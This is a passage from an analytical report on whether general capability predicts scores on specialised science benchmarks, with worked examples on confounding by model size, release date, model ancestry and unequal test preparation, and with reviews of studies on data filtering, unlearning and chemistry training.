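The correlation has fallen by a quarter, as it did in Kearns's data, even though shared ability accounts for all of the correlation. The same correlations would appear if size raised scores on each test separately and some unrelated common cause produced the rest of the correlation, so the two cases can't be distinguished from scores and sizes alone. Kearns accepts a version of this limit, writing that his model is purely observational and gives no rigorous basis for claims about causes.

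Whether to hold model size fixed depends on the question. If the question is how much an improvement in reasoning raises a virology score, size should be held fixed when larger models also store more facts about viruses. In the example above, this lowers the correlation, because models of one size vary less in ability, but it doesn't change how much each unit of ability adds to a test score. For estimating how much of the variation between existing models is general, holding size fixed is a problem because it removes the general variation that is associated with size.

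A worse mistake is to hold general ability fixed when estimating the total effect of size on virology scores. *Regression and Causality* (2020) states that holding fixed a variable that lies between a cause and its effect blocks the indirect path and biases the estimate of the total effect. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls this over-control bias. A researcher who did this might conclude that size hardly matters for virology scores when it matters a great deal through its effect on reasoning.

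Researchers cannot adjust for size in most of the strongest models, because the developers do not publish parameter counts. They can guess the sizes, but the guesses may determine the result. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, models with more parameters gave fewer answers that earned no credit, with a rank correlation of -0.69. That figure includes closed models with assigned sizes. Among the 14 open-weight models, size had no significant correlation with any measure of answer quality, although a sample that small could easily miss a real one. Size was also a weak predictor in the conformer study.

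### Release date

Release date is public for almost every model, so it is the natural substitute for size, but it also reflects other differences between models. *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) identifies size and release date as the two strongest correlates of benchmark scores, and attributes the effect of date partly to better training techniques and partly to more data. The first Llama models trained on about 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and later ones on roughly 15 trillion. Models released since late 2024 are also more likely to reason at length before they answer. Two models of the same size released two years apart may therefore differ in training techniques, amount of data and how long they reason.

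In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied Kearns's approach to release date, using scores Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. The main analysis covered 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations (each one model at one level of reasoning effort). Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then removed the time trend from every benchmark and repeated the factor analysis.

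| Unit of analysis | Leading factor's share, raw scores | After removing release date |
|---|---|---|
| 96 configurations | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| One row per model | 90.2% | 66.1% |

The shares come from an analysis with three factors. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, both before and after the adjustment, but a one-factor analysis would always give a share of 100%. Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 percentage points and reports the actual fall of 14.9 as a failed prediction. Missing the threshold by 0.1 points matters less than the uncertainty, because the 95% interval for the fall runs from -5.3 to 32.7 points and so includes both no change and a very large fall. On the central estimate, most of the general pattern remained after the adjustment, as it did when Krakauer removed a similar trend from far fewer models.

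Over-control is at least as serious a problem with release date as with model size. As Zhu points out, the part of the scores that varies with release date includes real improvement, and no leaderboard can separate that improvement from other effects of time.

### Comparing models from the same months

Simple arithmetic explains Epoch AI's remark that models released far apart in time rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. In an invented example, nine models, three from each of three years, are ranked from 1 (best) to 9 on a general test and on a virology benchmark.

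| Year of release | Ranks on the general test | Ranks of the same models in virology |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |
| 2024 | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| 2026 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |

Within each year, the two tests rank the models in exactly opposite orders, but the rank correlation across all nine models is 0.80, higher than Epoch AI's median for real benchmarks. A buyer who chose a virology model in 2026 by its general test score would have picked the worst of that year's three models for virology.

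Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing only models released within a few months of each other. If the data span several years, they can subtract each release window's average score from the scores of the models in it, then correlate the differences. In the example, that correlation is -1.

A narrow release-date window contains few models, and range restriction and ceiling effects can lower the correlation even if the two tests draw on a shared ability. Developers also often release large and small models at the same time, so a high correlation within a window could still come from differences in size.

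### Related models

Ancestry is harder to describe than size or release date, which are single numbers. Many developers start from a published model and train it further (fine-tuning). Others train a new model on the answers of an existing one (distillation). Even companies that share neither weights nor outputs train their models on much of the same public web text.

In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) reconstructed some of these relationships with a method from population genetics. They gave each model the openings of 128 short texts, asked for 32 continuations of each, and recorded the first four characters. Models with similar continuations count as close relatives. They used these similarities to build family trees of 111 open and 45 closed models. For five fine-tuned descendants of the open-weight model Mistral 7B, the tree matched the history their developers had published.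 Three older families, OPT, Pythia and Falcon, appeared close together, probably because all three had used versions of the same web archive.

The same distances predicted benchmark scores. Yax and colleagues left out one model family at a time, because scores within a family can be so similar that including other models from the same family would make prediction too easy. Across six benchmarks, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.68 on average, and the predictions explained about half of the variation in scores.

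This does not mean ancestry determines half of a model's score. The texts came from mathematics and programming, where good models may give similar continuations because the continuations are correct. When the whole family was left out, the predictions had to rely on resemblance to unrelated models, and one obvious source of that resemblance is similar ability.

Wrong answers are more revealing than right ones because there are usually several ways to be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly.

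| Source of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

In the Hugging Face data, agreement was about 7 points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture, with other measured characteristics held fixed. Accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. An analysis that grouped models by company would treat these two as independent.

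Random choice is too low a baseline, though, because both people and models are more likely to choose some wrong options than others. If the answer key is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for choosing the correct answer, which may partly explain why accurate models agree more. A similar caution applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 forecasting questions. The paper offers shared web text as one explanation, but an event that surprised everyone would also make all three forecasts wrong in the same direction.

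### How much ten related models can tell

Relatedness between models matters for a correlation between benchmarks because the usual significance tests treat each model as a separate piece of evidence. For example, they would count ten models from two families as ten independent data points.

| Family | General test | Virology benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| P | 30, 31, 32, 33, 34 | 21, 24, 22, 20, 23 |
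| Q | 60, 61, 62, 63, 64 | 51, 54, 52, 50, 53 |

The correlation across the ten models is 0.99. If the models were independent, a correlation this high would occur by chance less than one time in a million. But the correlation within each family is zero, so the result depends entirely on family Q being better than family P at both tests. The data are effectively two points, one per family, and two points always lie on a line. If the developer of family Q had neglected virology and its models had scored 30 points below family P's on that test, the correlation would have been -0.99.

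A formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of the loss. If n observations have an average pairwise correlation of r, they give about as much information about an average as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. Suppose ten models come from two families of five, with a correlation of 0.9 between models in the same family and 0 between models in different families. Of the 45 pairs, 20 are within a family, so the average correlation is 20 × 0.9 / 45, or 0.4. The ten models then give about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.4), or about 2.2, independent ones.

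Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families that judged the logical relation between sentences. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that even 32 judges supplied only about two independent votes on similar tasks. Choosing models from different families is not enough to fix this, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found shared errors that family did not explain. These figures concern mistakes on individual questions, so they don't give the effective number of models behind a correlation between benchmarks. That number depends on whether related models fall on the same side of the fitted line, which none of the three papers measured.

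Kearns's thesis is vulnerable to this problem. He kept all 4,395 models with complete results, but they share only 64 distinct architectures, an average of almost 70 models per architecture. Ilić and Gignac, by contrast, removed near-copies from an earlier version of the same leaderboard. Kearns reports that every raw correlation between subtasks was significant because the sample was so large, but the number of independent models is certainly much smaller. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, accounted for ancestry more fully. They treated each fine-tuned model's base model as a common cause and held it fixed before looking for relations between capabilities.

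Other sciences have faced the same problem. In 1889 Francis Galton objected to comparisons between societies that had borrowed customs from one another. According to *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022), anthropologists, biologists and linguists all began by choosing samples with few related cases, and biologists later developed methods that use the family tree. For language models, the first approach means keeping one model per family, which would leave very few at the frontier. With the second, researchers could compare each fine-tuned model with its parent. The two have the same size and ancestry, so if the fine-tuned model scores 10 points higher than its parent on a general test and 5 points higher in virology, neither size nor ancestry can explain the gains, although the content of the additional training still can.

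## Giving every model the same preparation before the test

Fine-tuning a parent model may expose it to material that resembles the tests. It is called contamination if the material includes the benchmark's own questions or answers, and test-task training if it includes only similar ones, such as thousands of other multiple-choice biology questions. Contamination is like seeing an exam paper in advance, and test-task training is like working through practice papers. Both can raise a student's mark, but only the practice helps with next year's exam.

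The line between contamination and test-task training is not always clear. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of cheating by AI agents, notes that a search for matching text misses paraphrased questions, and that a dataset derived from a benchmark can contaminate a model without copying the benchmark exactly. Developers can screen for such overlap. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for command-line agents. The developers checked these tasks against 3,251 items from existing benchmarks for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such checks guard against contamination but not test-task training, because the data is meant to give models practice at command-line work.

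### How preparation changes a correlation

Preparation can raise or lower the correlation between two benchmarks, depending on which models are prepared for which benchmark. In the invented scores below, preparing a model for a benchmark adds 20 points to its score.

| Model | One shared ability: general test | One shared ability: virology | Unrelated abilities: general test | Unrelated abilities: virology |
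|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 40 + 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| X | 45 | 45 | 50 | 40 |
| Y | 50 | 50 + 20 | 50 + 20 | 50 + 20 |
| Z | 55 | 55 | 40 + 20 | 50 + 20 |

When both tests depend on the same ability, the models' scores correlate perfectly without preparation. The correlation drops to -0.29 if the developer of W prepares only for the general test and the developer of Y prepares only for the virology test. When the tests depend on unrelated abilities, the correlation without preparation is zero. It rises to 0.89 if the developers of Y and Z prepare for both tests and the other developers prepare for neither.

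If all four developers prepared equally for both tests, every score would rise by 20 points and the correlations would return to 1 and 0. Researchers can't remove the preparation a model has already had, but they can give every model so much more of it that earlier differences stop mattering. If scores on the benchmarks then correlate more strongly, uneven preparation had lowered the correlation, and if they correlate less, it had raised it.

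### The lead of newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt were the first to try giving every model the same preparation on a large scale, in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025, first circulated in 2024). They took 56 base models (models with only their initial training and no later tuning for chat), ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and split them into those from before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to report practices such as mixing instructions and answers into the initial training data. Some developers also chose the data mixture that gave the best benchmark scores, which can favour test-like material even if nobody looks for it.

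To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted this equation:

expected accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the computation used in initial training, and c is the point where models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data and tested it again. They used about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks to prepare the models for multiple-choice tests, and about 600,000 problems to prepare them for mathematics.

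| Benchmark | Lead of newer models (points) | Difference after equal preparation (points, either direction) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH (hardest level) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

After fine-tuning, the difference was statistically significant only on MMLU-Pro and MATH. The question format may explain part of the remaining lead on MMLU-Pro, since its questions have ten options and most of the practice questions had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut the test questions to four options, the difference after fine-tuning fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

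They also produced the lead artificially by fine-tuning some of the older models, which then scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned both groups further, the lead shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

Contamination probably does not explain most of the newer models' lead, because the lead depended on the format of the questions. On ARC-Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles), newer models had no significant lead when researchers scored each answer by the probability the model gave it as a continuation of the question. They led by 12 points when the same questions came with lettered options. On MMLU, the lead almost disappeared when researchers removed the lettered options. A model that had memorised the answers should have kept at least some of its advantage in both formats.

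Skill with lettered options helps with medicine, law and biology questions alike, so practising it can raise many scores at once.

GPQA is the closest of these benchmarks to a specialised scientific test, and its creators restrict access to the questions to keep them out of training data. Newer models still scored higher on it until all the models were given the same practice. Restricting access may therefore prevent contamination without preventing training on the test task. But these results are weak evidence about scientific ability, because the best and worst of the 56 models were only about 10 points apart and none scored far above chance. The practice probably improved how the models chose between options more than how they reasoned about chemistry.

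### Agreement between 24 benchmarks

While Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues mostly studied how preparation changes the level of scores, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, looked at its effect on the agreement between benchmarks. They used 61 models from six families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi), none larger than 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks covering language, common sense, mathematics, science and medicine.

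Each benchmark came with its own training questions, separate from the test questions. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned every model on up to 50,000 of these training questions, going through the set five times at each of three learning rates, which control how strongly each example changes the model. They kept whichever version did best on another set of held-out questions, then gave it the test. Repeating this for each benchmark produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

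Fine-tuning raised the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. This means that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% of the time after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first principal component's share of the variation rose from 70% to 86%, and the second's fell from 13% to 7%. Zhang and colleagues call the fine-tuned models' scores "essentially rank one", meaning that a single number per model nearly reproduces them, though 14% of the variation still lies outside the first component.

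The average obscures the comparisons most relevant to specialised benchmarks. GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, is the closest of these tests to a general reasoning test. The table shows its agreement with five tests of science or medicine.

| Benchmark | Content | Tau with GSM8K, before | Tau with GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | Medical questions | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science questions | 0.44 | 0.75 |
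| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science questions | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| HeadQA | Healthcare questions | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| SciQ | Science questions by crowd workers | 0.36 | 0.59 |

Results on all five benchmarks agreed much better with arithmetic results after fine-tuning. But these are ordinary multiple-choice knowledge tasks, and most are far easier than anything in the Virology Capabilities Test.

### Whether preparation was hiding a common factor

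This suggests that unequal preparation had been hiding a common factor rather than creating one. If raw scores had agreed mainly because some developers prepared their models for every benchmark, equal preparation should have reduced that agreement, as it would for models W to Z when their abilities are unrelated.

However, the result shows only which effect was larger. Suppose the variation in scores on each of two tests is 100 units, of which 50 come from a shared ability, 10 from all-round preparation, 30 from preparation for that test alone and 10 from chance. The tests correlate at (50 + 10) / 100, or 0.60. Equal preparation removes the variation from both kinds of preparation, which leaves a correlation of 50 / 60, or 0.83. The correlation rises even though all-round preparation accounted for a sixth of the original agreement. Something like this is plausible, because the newer models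 in the earlier study led on every benchmark in the table.

Unequal preparation also cannot explain all of the increase. The eight Pythia models differ in size but were trained on the same data, so none was better prepared than another. Agreement between benchmarks within this family still rose from 0.25 to 0.88, the largest increase in any family.

The likely reason is a floor effect. Models that don't understand a test's format score near chance, so their order is mostly luck. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice lets much smaller models rise above chance. On MMLU, older models began to beat guessing at roughly the training compute used for Pythia 6.9B, but after 64,000 practice questions they did so at roughly the compute used for Pythia 410M. Fine-tuning can therefore remove differences in preparation and also reveal differences between models that don't show up in raw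 scores.

Sampling error is a less serious concern. When Zhang and colleagues treated two models as tied unless their scores differed significantly, average agreement still rose from 0.58 to 0.77. It also rose when they used only benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions.

### Whether fine-tuning rewards size

Larger models may learn more from the same practice questions. If so, fine-tuning would create agreement between benchmarks by turning each one into a test of how well a model learns from examples, which would depend on its size.

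Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. Among base models, the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at 0.78 on average, so the order was largely in place beforehand. Showing the models five worked examples in the prompt, which doesn't change their weights, also raised agreement between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.61.

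Neither finding rules out model size as an explanation, because larger models also predict text better and may make better use of examples. Comparing models of similar size is a more direct check.

| Parameters (billions) | Average tau before | Average tau after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
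| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Agreement rose in every group, so the benefit of equal preparation does not depend entirely on comparing large models with small ones. But agreement usually stayed far below 0.76. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order only 64% of the time even after fine-tuning, compared with 50% by chance. Someone choosing between two models of that size would learn little from one benchmark about which model does better on another.

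The same pattern appears within model families. The largest Pythia model used about 170 times as much computation in its initial training as the smallest, and agreement after fine-tuning was 0.88. Among the Yi models, the most computation used was less than twice the least, and agreement was only 0.30. Zhang and colleagues describe agreement within families as "near-perfect" in one abstract, which is fair for Pythia but not for Yi.

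Zhang and colleagues expected agreement to fall among models of one size, since the first component rises with the amount of computation. Such a fall would not show that size alone explains the agreement. Range restriction can also lower agreement within narrow groups, some of which contain only five or so models, and size may affect scores through a shared ability, as it may in Kearns's data.

The choice of benchmarks may also have increased the agreement between them. Zhang and colleagues left out five tests on which more than 20% of the models, mostly very small ones, did not improve with practice. Including these tests would probably have lowered the agreement after fine-tuning. Two of them, MedQA (medical exam questions) and LogiQA (logical reasoning), are closer than most of the remaining 24 to the reasoning and specialist knowledge this report is about. Zhang and colleagues also left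 out a paraphrase test that ranked models in roughly the opposite order to the others. This raised the agreement before fine-tuning and so made the improvement look smaller.

### Frontier models and laboratory protocols

Neither study covers the strongest current models. Several companies don't let outsiders fine-tune them easily, and the largest model in either study had 70 billion parameters. Frontier models have also had far more preparation than Pythia. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models gained comparatively little from extra practice, which suggests that equal preparation would change the rankings of today's leading models less on popular kinds of test, though it might still matter on less familiar ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that two factors are needed to describe the public scores of 84 frontier models. Uneven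 preparation is one possible source of the second factor.

Frontier models released within a few months of each other may also resemble the groups of similarly sized models more than the full set of 61. If they used similar amounts of computation, they would lack much of the variation that produced the agreement of 0.76.

For procedure tasks, the main obstacle is the lack of practice questions. Zhang and colleagues required at least 1,000 training examples per benchmark, but the Virology Capabilities Test has only 322 questions. The earlier study suggests a solution, because it used practice questions from other benchmarks. Practice on general multiple-choice questions was enough to remove the newer models' lead on ARC-Challenge, so it matters more that practice questions resemble the type of task than the particular test.

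Researchers could therefore write a large set of flawed protocols, fine-tune open-weight models of similar size on them, and test the models on an existing protocol benchmark. If scores on that benchmark then correlated more strongly with scores on general reasoning tests, lack of practice would explain at least part of the weak correlations seen on some specialised benchmarks. If the correlation stayed low, finding the error in a protocol would look more like a separate skill, or one that depends on facts missing from the practice questions. The result would describe what models can do after training, which matters for open-weight models because anyone can fine-tune them. For a closed model that users can only query, the score without this preparation is still the better guide to how it will perform.

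## Adding or removing scientific training

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues, gave every model the same practice. Other experiments change the scientific training of one model and compare it with an otherwise identical model. The two have the same size, architecture and age, so none of these can explain a difference in their scores, as they can when researchers compare finished models from different companies.

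Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model but leaves virology out of the second copy's training data. The second copy scores the same on general tests but 20 points lower in virology. General ability therefore can't determine the virology score by itself, though it may still contribute. A bright student who has never studied virology will fail a virology exam, even if intelligence helps students who have studied it.

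### Hazardous knowledge in ordinary models

Among models trained in the usual way, hazardous knowledge closely tracks general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They defined each model's general capability as its score on the first principal component of 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, common sense, reading and general knowledge. For 26 chat models, that component captured 70.8% of the variation in scores on those benchmarks.

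Their wider subject was "safetywashing", which means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They therefore scored every benchmark so that a higher number means a safer model. On WMDP, lower accuracy counts as safer, so the published correlations are negative. The table reverses the sign to show how accuracy on WMDP relates to general capability and training compute.

| Part of WMDP | Published rank correlation with capability | Accuracy and capability | Accuracy and training computation |
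|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | -0.875 | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | -0.811 | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | -0.860 | 0.860 | 0.857 |

These correlations are higher than the average of 0.675 between pairs of the general benchmarks. Some of the difference is expected, because a component derived from 12 benchmarks is a more reliable measure than any single benchmark. Some of the general benchmarks also test biology. One consists of medical exam questions, and MMLU has sections on virology and college biology.

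The last column suggests that scale could account for much of the pattern. The models ranged from one with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 70 billion or more, and a comparison this wide tends to produce high correlations between any two tests. Ren and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.965 between capability and computation for base models, and a similarly strong one for chat models. If it were also 0.965 for chat models, holding computation fixed would leave a partial correlation between capability and WMDP biology of

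(0.875 − 0.911 × 0.965) / √((1 − 0.911²) × (1 − 0.965²)) = −0.04

If the correlation between capability and computation were 0.90, the result would be 0.31 instead. Both results are rough because Ren and colleagues could estimate computation for only 21 of the 26 models. Holding computation fixed, like holding size fixed, may also remove real differences in general ability. The correlations alone therefore can't show whether a model could have general ability without doing well on scientific benchmarks, or the reverse.

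WMDP also rewards skill at multiple-choice tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, while random guessing scores 25%. Three language models shown only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. A model that is good at picking the option that looks most likely to be right would do well on both WMDP and MMLU without knowing any hazardous biology.

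This skill probably raises scores more than it changes the ranking. O'Brien and colleagues tested seven models on the full set of biology questions and on a version that hides the answer options. The two rankings correlate at 0.89, although the sample is small and several of the models are related.

### Filtering text before training

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on ordinary data and the others on data with most documents related to biological threats removed. Each model processed 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models received the same amount of training.

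The researchers built the filter by having a language model extract scientific terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology and check each term for relevance, which produced a list of 6,178 terms. A program then flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, which made up about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for a shorter final stage. The weak filter did the same for the main data, but in the final stage it kept flagged documents that a small classifier classified as harmless, which reduced the share removed to 5%.

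The filter also removed a lot of ordinary biology. In a test on labelled documents, the list flagged 98% of the hazardous ones, but 42% to 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The listed terms include T4 DNA ligase and Taq DNA polymerase, two enzymes that molecular biologists use routinely.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on two versions of WMDP's biology questions. For the multiple-choice version, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. For the completion version, they left the options out of the prompt, calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

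| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, completion | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
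| Average of the four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the completion version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the weakly filtered model scored 9 points above. The weakly filtered model may have kept some of the knowledge or still been using clues in the answer options. The average general score barely changed.

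The general scores are less precise than they appear in the table. The LAMBADA score was 7 points higher with the weak filter, although removing biology should not help a model predict the last word of a passage. O'Brien and colleagues also report two different LAMBADA scores for the unfiltered model, 47.1% and 51.9%. A loss of a point or two in general ability could therefore have gone unnoticed, but a loss as large as the one on WMDP would probably have shown up on MMLU.

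The filter might also have lowered the WMDP scores by removing documents that teach a model how to answer multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found this problem when comparing older and newer models. To check for it, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, which they had screened with the same list of terms. Both models gained about 2 points on WMDP, and the gap between them barely changed, from 9.7 points to 9.8. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore doesn't explain the gap.

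The unfiltered and weakly filtered models were only 0.1 points apart on MMLU but about 9 points apart on WMDP. So MMLU scores would not have predicted the WMDP difference, which is large given that the unfiltered model scored only 18 points above chance.

The experiment was narrow in scope. The models were small and weak by the standards of 2025, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them once they reached 50% on the full WMDP biology test. None of the general tests resembles ARC-AGI-2 or requires long chains of reasoning, so the results show only that the filter left general knowledge and common sense intact. It probably left abstract reasoning intact too, since that seems unlikely to depend on papers about viruses, but O'Brien and colleagues did not measure it.

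Filtering also has to be thorough to have this effect. Halving the amount of biology in the training data may make little difference, as the comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini suggested, because a fact that appears in hundreds of documents will still appear in many of them. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on the topic.

### Unlearning

Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge a model has already acquired. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with one of these methods, circuit breaking. They trained small additions to the unfiltered model so that texts on hazardous biology no longer produced their usual internal activity, while harmless texts still did.

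Circuit breaking reduced WMDP scores about as much as filtering did, slightly more on the multiple-choice version and slightly less on the completion version. The two methods are very different, but both lowered this specialised score with similarly small effects on general scores.

Filtering and unlearning support slightly different conclusions. A filtered model has seen few of the relevant documents, so it most likely scores low because it lacks the facts. After unlearning, a model may still store the facts in a form it no longer uses. O'Brien and colleagues argue that methods applied after training rarely change a model's internal knowledge deeply. Unlearning therefore shows that a model's performance in a field can fall without a similar fall in its general capability, but it is weaker evidence than filtering that the model's knowledge of the field can do so.

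### Adding chemistry

In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FutureHouse added scientific training instead. They trained Mistral-Small-24B, a general open-weight model with 24 billion parameters, on 640,730 chemistry problems to produce ether0.

In most of the problems, the answer is a molecule or a reaction. One task is to propose a reaction that makes a given molecule from ingredients chemists can buy, and another is to change a molecule so that it dissolves better in water. The model writes molecules in SMILES, a text notation in which ethanol is CCO. Computer programs check the answers, sometimes with the help of a separate prediction model.

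The training began with about 14,000 examples of written reasoning from another model, DeepSeek-R1. These mainly taught the format, because DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many of the tasks. Narayanan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem repeatedly and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answer that succeed. They compared each answer with the others to the same problem:

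advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model gives four answers to a problem, and only one is correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer an advantage of -0.58, so training pushes the model towards the correct answer. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the problem. The method can therefore only improve skills that a model already shows occasionally.

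Narayanan and colleagues trained seven specialist models in this way, each on one group of related tasks. They then trained a single model on the specialists' successful answers and finished with reinforcement learning on all the tasks together.

On problems held back from training, ether0 had the highest accuracy of all the models tested in every category with open answers. The other models included general ones, such as OpenAI's o1 and versions of Claude, and chemistry models from other developers. On the multiple-choice questions, ether0 scored 50.1%, slightly below o1's 52.2%. The general models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may have caught up.

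Narayanan and colleagues report that, after its extra chemistry training, ether0 lost the original model's ability to chat and follow general instructions. Its chemistry scores rose while at least some general skills declined, which a single shared ability can't explain. The decline doesn't show that reasoning got worse, since a model can lose the ability to chat and still solve puzzles. Scores on general reasoning tests before and after the training would be better evidence.

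ether0 was trained on these types of problem and the general models were not, which probably explains a large part of its lead. A larger general model with the same chemistry training might well beat ether0. Such differences in training are one reason a general score can wrongly predict a chemistry score.

### The contribution of general training and reasoning

Other results from ether0 suggest that general ability plays a role. Narayanan and colleagues compared it with the Molecular Transformer, a program built only to predict the products of chemical reactions. After training on about 46,000 reactions, ether0 predicted 70% of the products correctly. The Molecular Transformer scored 64.1% after training on nearly 480,000 reactions, and less than 30% when the researchers retrained it from scratch on ether0's smaller set.

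The earlier training of Mistral-Small-24B seems to have helped ether0 learn from far fewer examples than the Molecular Transformer needed. General reasoning ability could explain this, but Mistral-Small-24B was probably also trained on a lot of chemistry text from the web. It is also much larger than the Molecular Transformer, so we can't identify the cause from this comparison.

In a more controlled comparison, Narayanan and colleagues trained a second model on the same problems and answers as ether0, but deleted the written reasoning from the training examples. The model that reasoned did better on most tasks. Its advantage was largest on tasks such as finding a molecule with a given formula and chemical groups, where it also learnt to check its work and go back after a mistake. Reasoning had no clear benefit for changing a molecule's solubility or completing a partly written molecule.

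This comparison nearly isolates the effect of general ability, which would require changing reasoning while keeping exposure to the field the same. However, the deleted reasoning was about chemistry, so the second model also saw less chemical text. The result still suggests that reasoning contributes to some specialised scores and hardly affects others within the same field.

### Medical versions of general models

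Adding specialised training doesn't always raise specialised scores. In 2023 and 2024, several groups further trained general models such as Llama 2 on medical text, mostly articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten of these medical models with the general models they were built from. Both models in each pair had the same architecture and size, so they differed only in the medical training.

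In earlier evaluations, some developers had compared their medical model only with unrelated models, and none of the developers whose models Jeong and colleagues examined had tested whether the improvements were statistically significant. Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt that suits one model can put another at a disadvantage.

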